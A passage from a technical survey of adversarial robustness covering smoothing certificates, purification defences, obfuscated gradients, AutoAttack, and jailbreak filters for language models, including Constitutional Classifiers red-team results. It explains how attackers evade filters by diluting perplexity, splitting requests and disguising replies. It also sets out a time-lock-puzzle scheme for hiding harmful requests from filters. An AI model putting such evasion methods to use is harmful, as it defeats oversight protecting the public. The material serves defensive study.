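The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.5, it typically moves an ImageNet image by an ℓ2 distance of 194, more than 160 times the certified radius of 1.16. Ordinary classifiers do badly on such noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on them. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images from 67% to 44%.

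*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced a way to keep an existing classifier by training a second network to remove the noise first. The proof still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier. But certified accuracy on ImageNet was only 33% at a radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the purpose-built denoiser with a published diffusion model. They chose the diffusion step whose noise matches σ, used the model to estimate the clean image in one pass, and gave that estimate to a published classifier. Running the full process of many small steps was slower and less accurate, probably because each step adds new noise and loses information about the original.

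At a radius of 0.5, this method certified 71.1% of ImageNet images without any new training, 14 percentage points more than any earlier method. Part of the gain probably came from the classifier, which had been trained on extra data that the earlier methods did not use.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) report the highest recent figures in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. The denoiser's output differs slightly from real photographs, so they searched for noise that made the denoised images especially hard to classify and fine-tuned the classifier on those images. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with clean accuracy in brackets.

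| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 19% (44%) | 12% (44%) | 500 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 29.5% (60.0%) | 13.1% (60.0%) | 1,000 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) | 40% (68%) | 29% (68%) | 100 |

With 100 test images, a result of 74% is compatible with a true figure between about 65% and 82%, so the lead at radius 0.5 is not established. The improvement at radius 3.0 is much clearer.

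Each row combines results from more than one model, because the researchers picked the best noise level for each radius. A developer has to choose one level before putting a model into service. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, ran Carlini and colleagues' method at fixed levels. With σ = 0.5 it certified 64.4% of images at radius 0.5 and none at radius 2.0, which is larger than any radius that 10,000 noisy copies can certify at that noise level. With σ = 1 it certified 47.8% and 24.0% at the same two radii. Sun and colleagues' own system chooses a noise level for each image, and a second smoothed classifier certifies that no change to the image within the radius would alter that choice. It certified 60.6% and 17.0%, between the results for the two fixed levels at each radius.

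### What the certificate covers

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base network may be as easy to fool as before, and the certificate does not cover a service that runs the base network once per image to save money. Denoising an image once, without adding noise and taking a vote, gives no certificate either.

A service that takes a vote usually uses fewer noisy copies of the input than the certifier. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' classifier made an ImageNet prediction in 0.15 seconds, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate, but it abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can force more abstentions by moving an input almost to the edge of its certified radius, where the vote may be nearly even. The certificate doesn't prevent this, because it rules out only a change to another label.

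Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images, at 110 seconds each, takes more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. They train another network to predict the vote in a single run and use held-out images to work out how much to discount its predictions. This discount is reliable for new images of the same kind, but an attacker's images may differ.

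The method in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) accounts for altered inputs. It needs 51 runs per image instead of 2,000, and at a radius of 0.14 it approved 56% of ImageNet images, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing. It guarantees only that, on average over future inputs, at most 5% will be both mislabelled because of an attack and approved. An attacker who can choose which images to alter may target that 5%.

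Ordinary smoothing has a different kind of error. At α = 0.001, up to one certification attempt in a thousand may give a radius that is too large, but a valid certificate covers every change within the radius. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even this error rate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing it takes many more samples. The claim about samples is overstated. When the vote is unanimous, doubling the number of samples, *n*, keeps the bound α^(1/*n*) the same as α falls from one in a thousand to one in a million.

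Changes measured by ℓ∞ distance are a more serious problem. If an attacker can change each of *d* numbers by ε, the ℓ2 distance can reach ε√*d*. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 numbers, so √*d* is 388, and a radius of 1.16 covers an ℓ∞ change of only 0.003, which is less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. Covering the usual limit of 4/255 would require a radius of 6.1, twice the largest in the table. Cohen and colleagues showed that, with Gaussian noise and no information beyond the vote, the set of changes that anyone can certify is exactly an ℓ2 ball, so a better calculation wouldn't help. Larger pictures tolerate more noise before their content disappears, which offsets some of the loss.

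On CIFAR-10, where each image consists of 3,072 numbers, how these certificates compare with those from certified training depends on ε. An ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 fits inside an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, at which Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of images after fine-tuning the classifier. This is about as good as the best networks from certified training in the previous section. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Sun and colleagues certified 8.8% of images at a radius of 1.75, while SortNet reaches about 40% at 8/255.

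The radius also varies greatly between inputs. When Jung and Szyller ran their test on a smoothed classifier, the mean certified radius was 0.061 on the mislabelled images and 0.449 on ordinary ones, so small radii indicated the weak inputs. They found no adversarial example inside any certified radius.

### Deleting and masking words

Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for text, but the developer can hide words at random instead. Suppose a classifier screens 100-word prompts for harmful requests, and each noisy copy keeps ten random words and masks the other 90. If an attacker replaces three words, the share of copies that contain none of the replacements is

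(90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.727.

Those copies are the same before and after the attack, so the vote can shift by at most 27.3 percentage points. If "harmful" had at least 80% of the vote, it keeps at least 52.7% and still wins. Against four replacements, the guaranteed share falls to 45.2%, which is too low for a certificate.

This calculation doesn't allow for inserted words, which shift the words after them. *AdaptDel* (2025) handles insertions by deleting words at random. If the developer deletes each word with probability 0.9, three inserted words all disappear from 73% of copies, but a 20-word string added to the end of a prompt disappears completely from only 12%. To remove that string from more than half the copies, the developer would have to delete almost 97% of all words, leaving about three from a 100-word prompt, which is too few for most classifiers to judge the request.

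For jailbreaks, such a certificate shows that a few edits to one prompt will not change a filter's decision on it. It does not cover a prompt with the same purpose but different wording, which a jailbreaker is free to write.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2025) describes SmoothLLM, which protects the language model's own replies. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes characters at random in each, runs the model on all of them and aggregates the results. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once some number *k* of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds. In tests with the GCG and PAIR attacks, the success rate fell gradually as more characters changed, so the paper assumes only that the attack fails with a certain probability.

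Voting helps a great deal if altering a prompt usually breaks the attack. If an attack has a 20% chance of working on each altered copy, it has only a 0.6% chance of working on more than half of ten copies. But a jailbreak that depends on its meaning may survive typing errors. If it has a 60% chance of working on each copy, it has a 63% chance of working on more than half of them. Both versions of the certificate assume something about how attacks behave, and researchers can test that assumption only on attacks they already have.

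Images given to a language model are an easier case because Gaussian noise works on them. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports certified robustness against jailbreak-style changes to the image, but its certificates don't cover changes to the accompanying text.

### Recomputing a certificate by queries

A verifier can recompute a smoothing certificate without the weights. The verifier adds the noise, sends the noisy copies to the base classifier, counts the labels and applies the formula. This requires the following:

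- access to the base classifier, including any denoiser, and not just to the smoothed service, which returns the winner without the size of its majority;
- the noise distribution, σ and the scale of the inputs (Carlini and colleagues' diffusion model takes pixel values from −1 to 1, so they had to halve their radii to compare them with results on the usual scale from 0 to 1);
- enough queries, though often far fewer than the developer used, since 2,000 unanimous votes at σ = 0.5 already support a radius of 1.35.

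The verifier should draw the noise independently. Each run of the procedure can produce a false certificate with probability up to α, so a developer who repeats it with new noise and publishes the best result can eventually get one. The verifier's radius will differ slightly from the developer's even if both are honest, because the votes are random.

The verifier also has to check the theorem. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) recomputed certificates from the released model of AuditVotes, a method that discards some votes before counting. The published theorem used each label's share of the remaining votes, but its proof used shares of all votes, including those discarded. If 1,000 copies give 600 usable votes, 570 for A and 30 for the runner-up, then at σ = 0.5, ignoring sampling error, the radius is 0.82 using shares of the remaining votes and 0.51 using shares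 of all votes. Rerunning the developer's code would have reproduced the larger radius. Sun and colleagues reduce the risk of such a mismatch by publishing their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

Even if the formula and the count are right, the theorem still assumes one fixed base classifier. A dishonest server could break this assumption by recognising a burst of noisy copies of the same picture and giving them all the same label. The verifier would then compute the maximum radius for a classifier that no customer uses.

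The service must also add noise of the stated kind to each input and take the vote. Zargarbashi and colleagues specify that the noise must be fresh for every query and unknown to the attacker. If the service reused the same 100 noise patterns, an attacker who knew them could optimise a change to the input against those patterns, and the certificate would not apply. The verifier can't find out how the service draws its noise by querying the base classifier.

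## Transforming and filtering inputs

A smoothing certificate can take 100,000 runs of the network. Many developers have tried a method that takes much less computation. They alter each input once, in a way that should disrupt an attacker's changes, and pass the result to an ordinary classifier. Developers of language models more often add a *filter*, a separate model or rule that screens inputs or outputs. Both methods can protect an existing model without retraining it. Neither provides a certificate, so how far a hardening claim based on them can be trusted depends on the attacks used to test it.

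### Image transformations

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) tests five ways of altering an image before classification:

- Cropping and rescaling moves the attacker's changes to new positions, where they may no longer work together.
- Reducing the number of colour levels, here to eight, rounds small changes away.
- JPEG compression discards fine detail, which should include the attacker's changes.
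- Total variance minimisation drops random pixels and fills the gaps so that the picture is as smooth as possible.
- Image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images.

With the best of these, an ImageNet classifier still labelled more than 60% of attacked images correctly. Some arithmetic shows why that result deserved suspicion. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, eight colour levels are about 36 apart. Every pixel value from 92 to 108 is rounded to 109, so an attacker who can change a value of 100 by 8 achieves nothing. But a value of 95, which also becomes 109, becomes 73 if the attacker first lowers it to 87. If pixel values are evenly spread, a shift of 8 carries about 22% of them over a rounding boundary. Those pixels each move by about 36 and the rest don't change, so the average shift is still about 8. The attack on the linear cat-and-dog classifier described earlier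 would therefore still move its score by about 0.96.

Rounding does remove the gradient. A tiny change to a pixel value almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to move in. The attack fails, and a tester may conclude that the classifier is robust.

### Obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how common this mistake was. It uses the term *obfuscated gradients* for defences whose design denies the attacker a useful gradient but does not remove the adversarial examples. Gradients can be missing or wrong because of steps such as rounding, vary from run to run because the defence acts at random, or shrink to nothing or grow out of control in a very long chain of computation. The researchers used a different technique against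 each problem.

For steps such as rounding, they invented *backward pass differentiable approximation*, or BPDA. Write *g* for the transformation and *f* for the classifier. The attacker runs *f*(*g*(*x*)) as usual, but when computing the gradient replaces *g* with a smooth function that behaves similarly. A transformation that cleans up images returns something close to its input, so the simplest replacement is a function that returns its input unchanged. Its derivative is 1, which gives

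∇ₓ *f*(*g*(*x*)) ≈ ∇*f*, evaluated at *g*(*x*).

In the rounding example, this gives the attacker the linear classifier's weights, which are enough to construct the attack. On a real network each step is slightly wrong, so the attack takes more steps but usually still succeeds. The attacker has to keep the real transformation in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues replaced it there too, the attack became much weaker or failed completely.

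An attacker can overcome a randomized defence by averaging over its random choices. One such defence rescaled each image to a random size and placed it at random inside a slightly larger frame, which allows about 12,500 combinations. Its designers attacked a small, fixed selection of them, and the classifier kept 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally labelled correctly. They dismissed an attack on a larger selection as computationally impossible. But an attacker doesn't have to try every combination, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The attacker can draw a few combinations at random, average their gradients, take a step and draw again. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero with this method, called *expectation over transformation*, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

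Two defences used a generative model to *purify* images. PixelDefend searched near the input for an image to which the model assigned a higher probability, on the theory that adversarial examples are improbable images. Its designers thought nobody could attack the whole system because the gradient vanished in the long purification computation. BPDA avoids that problem by skipping this computation in the backward pass, and it cut accuracy from 46% to 9%. Defense-GAN replaced each image with the nearest one its generator could produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The actual defence changed many of them because its search was imperfect, so the best attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

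These defences were among nine accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with claims of white-box robustness but no certificate. The table shows their results. A dash means the source gives no figure. The test sets and limits on the attacker differ between rows.

| Defence | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
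| Input transformations | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Random removal of neurons | – | 0% |
| Detection by distance to neighbouring images | – | 5% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | – | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 45.8% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% |

Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially. The two defenses that withstood attack were both forms of adversarial training.

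Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, made adversarial training less effective when its designers combined the two. They reported 80% accuracy, but a new attack reduced it to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

A careful reader could have spotted the problem in the designers' own results. Adversarial examples copied from another model had reduced accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack had reduced it only to 80%. An attacker with more information should do at least as well. Athalye and colleagues list this among five signs of obfuscated gradients:

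- One-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the changes still fails on some images, although it could replace the picture entirely.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- Raising ε doesn't raise the attack's success rate.

Each of these signs means that the attack is working badly, so the reported accuracy is little evidence of the model's robustness. The absence of the signs is less conclusive. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) observe in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, even though some defences obfuscate gradients without showing the signs. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might not cover every case.

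### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion models revived purification because they generate images much better than earlier models. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds enough noise to an image to swamp the attacker's changes, then removes the noise in many small steps. The 2026 survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* describes it as the standard diffusion-based defence for images. Unlike denoised smoothing, DiffPure does not classify by majority vote and provides no certificate.

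DiffPure is hard to test because its computation is random and very long. The simplest form of BPDA, which computes gradients as if the purifier did nothing, doesn't help much. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how several purifiers treat clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression return almost the same image, so the approximation gives a good gradient. Diffusion purifiers change even clean images substantially, which makes the approximation inaccurate. If this form of BPDA fails against a diffusion purifier, that is weak evidence of robustness. The paper also found that purifiers rarely restore the original image. More often they smooth the attacker's changes into some consistent direction, which may or may not be harmless.

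*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) analysed how researchers had been testing these defences and recommended a more reliable procedure. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a thorough re-evaluation which found that earlier work had overestimated the gains. *ADBM* (2024) reports results on CIFAR-10 under an attack that computes the gradient through the whole purification process and averages over the noise. DiffPure with 100 denoising steps had a robust accuracy of 45.83% and a clean accuracy of 90.49%. The robust accuracy is almost the same as Mądry and colleagues reported for adversarial training in 2017, and by 2024 the best adversarially trained networks were above 70%. Adding more noise before purification made DiffPure more robust but less accurate on clean images, the same trade-off as in randomized smoothing.

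The early figures lasted partly because a proper test takes so much computation. To compute the full gradient, an attacker has to keep or recompute the intermediate results of every denoising step. Newer attacks limit the memory required by working through the chain one segment at a time. *Keep It Real* (2025) trained a separate network to imitate a diffusion purifier so that it could use that network's gradients, but didn't take the approach further after an attack on 100 images took about 2,000 hours of GPU time. A direct attack on a weaker purifier with nine steps worked, but still occupied two large processors for two days. Athalye and colleagues had argued years earlier that slowing an attack down doesn't count as robustness, because the adversarial example exists whether it takes one second to find or ten.

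Randomness complicates the scoring too. Suppose an altered image fools the classifier in 20% of runs. A test that runs each image once would put robust accuracy on such images at 80%, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has an 89% chance of fooling the classifier at least once. The noise can also cause mistakes on unaltered images, as *Keep It Real* observed, so a single error doesn't prove that an attack worked.

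More recent attacks have also dropped the usual distance limits. DiffBreak, which Kassis and colleagues published in 2025, makes broad, gradual changes across an image and uses a measure of visual similarity to keep them inconspicuous. In tests for *TARO* (2026), it reduced the robust accuracy of two standard purifiers, a version of DiffPure and a one-step denoiser, to 0.0%. Two newer purifiers, including one that *TARO* introduces, did substantially better, but the test used only 64 images at a time because it required so much computation. The 0.0% doesn't replace ADBM's 45.83%, since the attacker was allowed different changes.

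Text purifiers have not yet been tested this way. According to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, nobody has published an adaptive attack that breaks the two main diffusion-based ones, DiffuseDef and MaskPure. Given what happened with image purifiers, the lack of a published attack is little evidence that they are robust, and they still need to be tested.

### Perplexity checks and paraphrasing

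The simplest filters for language models look for text that no person would write. Token-swapping attacks such as GCG tend to produce gibberish. A filter can detect this by computing the text's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a language model predicts it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) · Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁) ),

where *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as unsure, on average, as if it had been choosing between 20 equally likely tokens.

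If an ordinary request of 80 tokens with a perplexity of 20 is followed by 20 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 10,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 69, so a filter with a threshold of 100 would let it through. Checking each stretch of 20 tokens separately would catch the gibberish, but it would also make false alarms more likely, because a product code or a line in a rare language can also be hard to predict. This check would still miss attacks written in fluent prose. PAIR has a language model write its prompts, so they are likely to have low perplexity. An attacker who knows about the filter can also make low perplexity one of the goals of a token search.

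Paraphrasing, in which another model rewrites the prompt before the protected model receives it, is closer to the image transformations. It should break an attack that depends on exact tokens, for the same reason that SmoothLLM's random typing errors do. But a role-play scenario survives because a good paraphrase preserves its meaning. Paraphrasing also damages harmless prompts in which the exact wording matters, such as a request to correct code. The paraphraser is also a language model that an attacker can target.

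### How Anthropic trains its classifiers

To catch attacks written in fluent prose, a filter has to classify text by its meaning. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such filters for Anthropic's Claude models. They are meant to stop *universal* jailbreaks, which work across a whole class of requests, here requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak that works on only one question is much less dangerous, because someone with no expertise would need reliable answers to many questions in a row to make such a weapon.

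The developers train the classifiers as follows:

1. Write a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. It permits explaining school chemistry, for example, and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals.
2. Have a language model without safety training write requests and replies in each category, and remove any refusals.
3. Multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
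4. Have a model invent further attacks from descriptions of existing ones.
5. Add harmless requests from contractors, then train one language model to classify inputs and another to classify outputs.

The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones, because training on them teaches the classifier to distinguish a chemistry lesson from instructions for making a weapon. If a new danger appears, the developers can edit the constitution and generate new training data.

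While the reply is still appearing, the output classifier estimates after each token how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the service stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. A stopped reply can't resume, so one mistakenly high estimate is enough to cut off a harmless reply. To account for this, training gradually switches from scoring each estimate separately to scoring the highest estimate so far.

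### The 2025 results

Sharma and colleagues had people attack a prototype, and Anthropic paid for successful attacks. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any commercial service.

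A later version, for chemical weapons only, was much more practical. It raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. On a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. No single system both withstood 3,000 hours of attack and refused almost nothing extra, though it is easy to combine the two versions' results into that claim.

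In a public demonstration described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants then tried to get the practical kind of system to answer eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline. A real attacker would lack the participants' automatic grader, which indicated when an answer was good enough, but might have more than seven days.

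In the earlier test, a fault in the service let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged a reply. This made it appear that a participant had found a universal jailbreak. A verifier who examined only the classifier's weights would have missed the fault.

### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, started from two weaknesses of the earlier design. Attackers could split a request into harmless-looking pieces and scatter them through a long prompt. They could also have the model disguise its reply, and the output classifier could not identify the reply's subject without access to the prompt. Disguising replies makes the model less capable. Two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other. The difference between those two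 scores suggests that a persistent attacker could find a disguise that reduces capability less.

The researchers replaced the input and output classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the reply together with the prompt. This worked better but took 50% more computation, so they added a first-stage classifier that needs less computation and selects which exchanges to examine further. In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of activations that the protected model already computes, so it adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The final score combines the two because they make different mistakes and together catch more than either alone.

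The table compares the designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that, on more than five of eight questions, gets at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computation, relative to the earlier design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
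| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the classifiers add about 1% to the computation needed to run the protected model, compared with 23.7% for the earlier design. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the earlier design on production traffic, it refused only 0.073% of requests, and the drop from that rate to 0.05% is about a third.

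The evidence that the final version is more robust is weaker than it looks in the table. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of no more than one. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which they aren't, and the researchers had also changed the questions and the payments. The single vulnerability took 30 hours to find, while one universal attack against the exchange classifier alone took 100 hours.

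Paid participants found no universal jailbreak for the final version. They had found none for the preceding two-classifier version either, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its classifiers. The classifiers did not yet meet the standard that Anthropic believes more capable models require.

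### A cryptographic limit on filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that no general method, including better training, can guarantee a filter that catches every harmful prompt if the filter is much weaker than the model. They show that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a way of writing harmful prompts for it such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

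The proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, a calculation that takes a known amount of time and that extra processors can't speed up. The standard example starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, the product of two secret primes. With *n* = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip the repeated squaring by replacing the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is also 16. With large primes and a billion squarings, this shortcut still takes only a few thousand multiplications.

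An attacker could use this as follows:

1. Make up a puzzle, solve it by the shortcut and use the solution as a key to encrypt a harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. Generate an innocent-looking prompt with an ordinary text generator, but let those bits make its random choices. If four next words are equally likely, for instance, two bits select one of them.
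3. Send the prompt. The filter sees text that is statistically just like innocent text. It would have to solve the puzzle to find anything wrong, and it doesn't have time.
4. The model works out which bits produced the words, solves the puzzle the long way, decrypts the request and obeys it.

The theorem depends on several assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, which most cryptographers would accept, although a quantum computer would break the version above. The filter must be much faster than the model and let innocent prompts through. It can query the model during training but can't use the model's weights when screening prompts. The most questionable assumption is in step 4, where the model looks for hidden puzzles in its prompts and follows the instructions they contain. No ordinary model does that, and Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived.

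They answer that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until somebody exploited them. Their example is a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, which an attacker used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. The precedent is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but neither shows that any existing model has the weakness, because the theorem says only that some model defeats every fast filter. An attacker could ask an ordinary model in plain words to decode a hidden message, but then the filter could read the instruction. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication.

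The result matters more if the verifier distrusts the developer, who could train a model to behave as in step 4. Ball and colleagues prove stronger versions for this situation. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, no practical filter can detect the harmful prompts, even one with far more computing power than the model. This proof replaces time-lock puzzles with a weaker and more widely accepted assumption. A verifier therefore can't make an untrusted model safe just by putting a trusted prompt filter in front of it.

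Rewriting prompts instead of rejecting them may not be enough either. Ball and colleagues show that if a watermark hidden in text can survive a certain class of edits, a hidden request can survive them too. Nobody has a watermark that provably survives every rewrite, so their theorem doesn't rule out thorough paraphrasing as a defense.

A filter on the model's output has more information to use, because a decrypted request usually leads to a recognisable answer. Ball and colleagues also have a theorem about output filters, but it applies only to harm that no efficient procedure can recognise. They suggest the example of a business plan that subtly steers a company away from certain groups of clients. Such a plan is much harder to detect than a weapons recipe in plain language.

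A developer could also make the filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the developer might then as well use the filter in place of the model, and would still have to make sure the filter was safe. They conclude that safety can't come entirely from outside the model. Anthropic's probe partly addresses this, though its designers chose it mainly because it takes little compute. It reads the protected model's activations, so it can use whatever decoding the model has done. The theorem doesn't cover such a filter, but nobody has proved that one would catch every harmful prompt.

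## Testing a defended classifier by attacking it

If an attack on a classifier finds an adversarial example, the classifier is not robust at that image. Anyone can confirm the example by checking that the change is within ε and running the classifier once. A failed attack is much less informative, because it may have missed an adversarial example.

Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and adding attacks can only lower that bound. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on images 1 to 4 of a set of ten, and another fools it on images 3 to 6. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they give 40%, because an image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. (Estimating accuracy on new images adds sampling error, which can go either way. For a result of 50% on 1,000 images, it is about 3 points.)

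A weak attack also produces a better-looking figure, so a developer has little incentive to keep searching.

### AutoAttack

By 2020, most designers of defences were testing them with projected gradient descent, choosing the step size, the number of steps and the loss themselves. Croce and Hein wanted a test that needed no tuning, so that the result would not depend on who ran it (*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, 2020). They traced many of projected gradient descent's failures to its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative log of the probability that the classifier gives the right label.

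The problem with cross-entropy is easy to reproduce. Suppose a classifier gives three labels scores of 5, 3 and 1, and the first label is right. Its probability is 0.87. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the classifier's answers, but the other labels' probabilities fall to about 10⁻⁸⁷ or less, which the computer rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss is then also zero, which stops the attack. Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the *difference of logits ratio*, or DLR:

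−(*z*_right − *z*_wrong) / (*z*₁ − *z*₃),

where *z*_wrong is the highest score of any wrong label, and *z*₁ and *z*₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. It equals −0.5 for scores of 5, 3 and 1, and also for 500, 300 and 100. It becomes positive once the classifier gives a wrong label.

Their suite, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with the same settings on every model:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is projected gradient descent with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them at set checkpoints if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best point so far.
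- **APGD with a targeted DLR loss** aims in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that alters the label, instead of the highest loss within a fixed limit.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. In the remaining case, it came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken far more computation. The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 models, named after their lead designers, with ε at or very near 8/255. All figures are percentages.

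| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Chan | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

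Three of the four attacks failed badly on at least one model. APGD with cross-entropy hardly affected Pang's model, which two other attacks broke completely. FAB had no effect on Xiao's. Only the DLR attack was consistently strong, though it fell almost 14 points short of the full suite on Xiao's model. Mądry's adversarially trained network scored just 3 points below its reported accuracy.

AutoAttack remains a common benchmark. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it to compare models on 1,024 images. But Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, not a final one. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how the RobustBench leaderboard allows for stronger attacks by listing each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside its best known accuracy, which takes them into account.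 Because the suite is fixed and public, a designer can also build a defence that defeats those four attacks in particular, intentionally or not.

### Attacks designed for one defence

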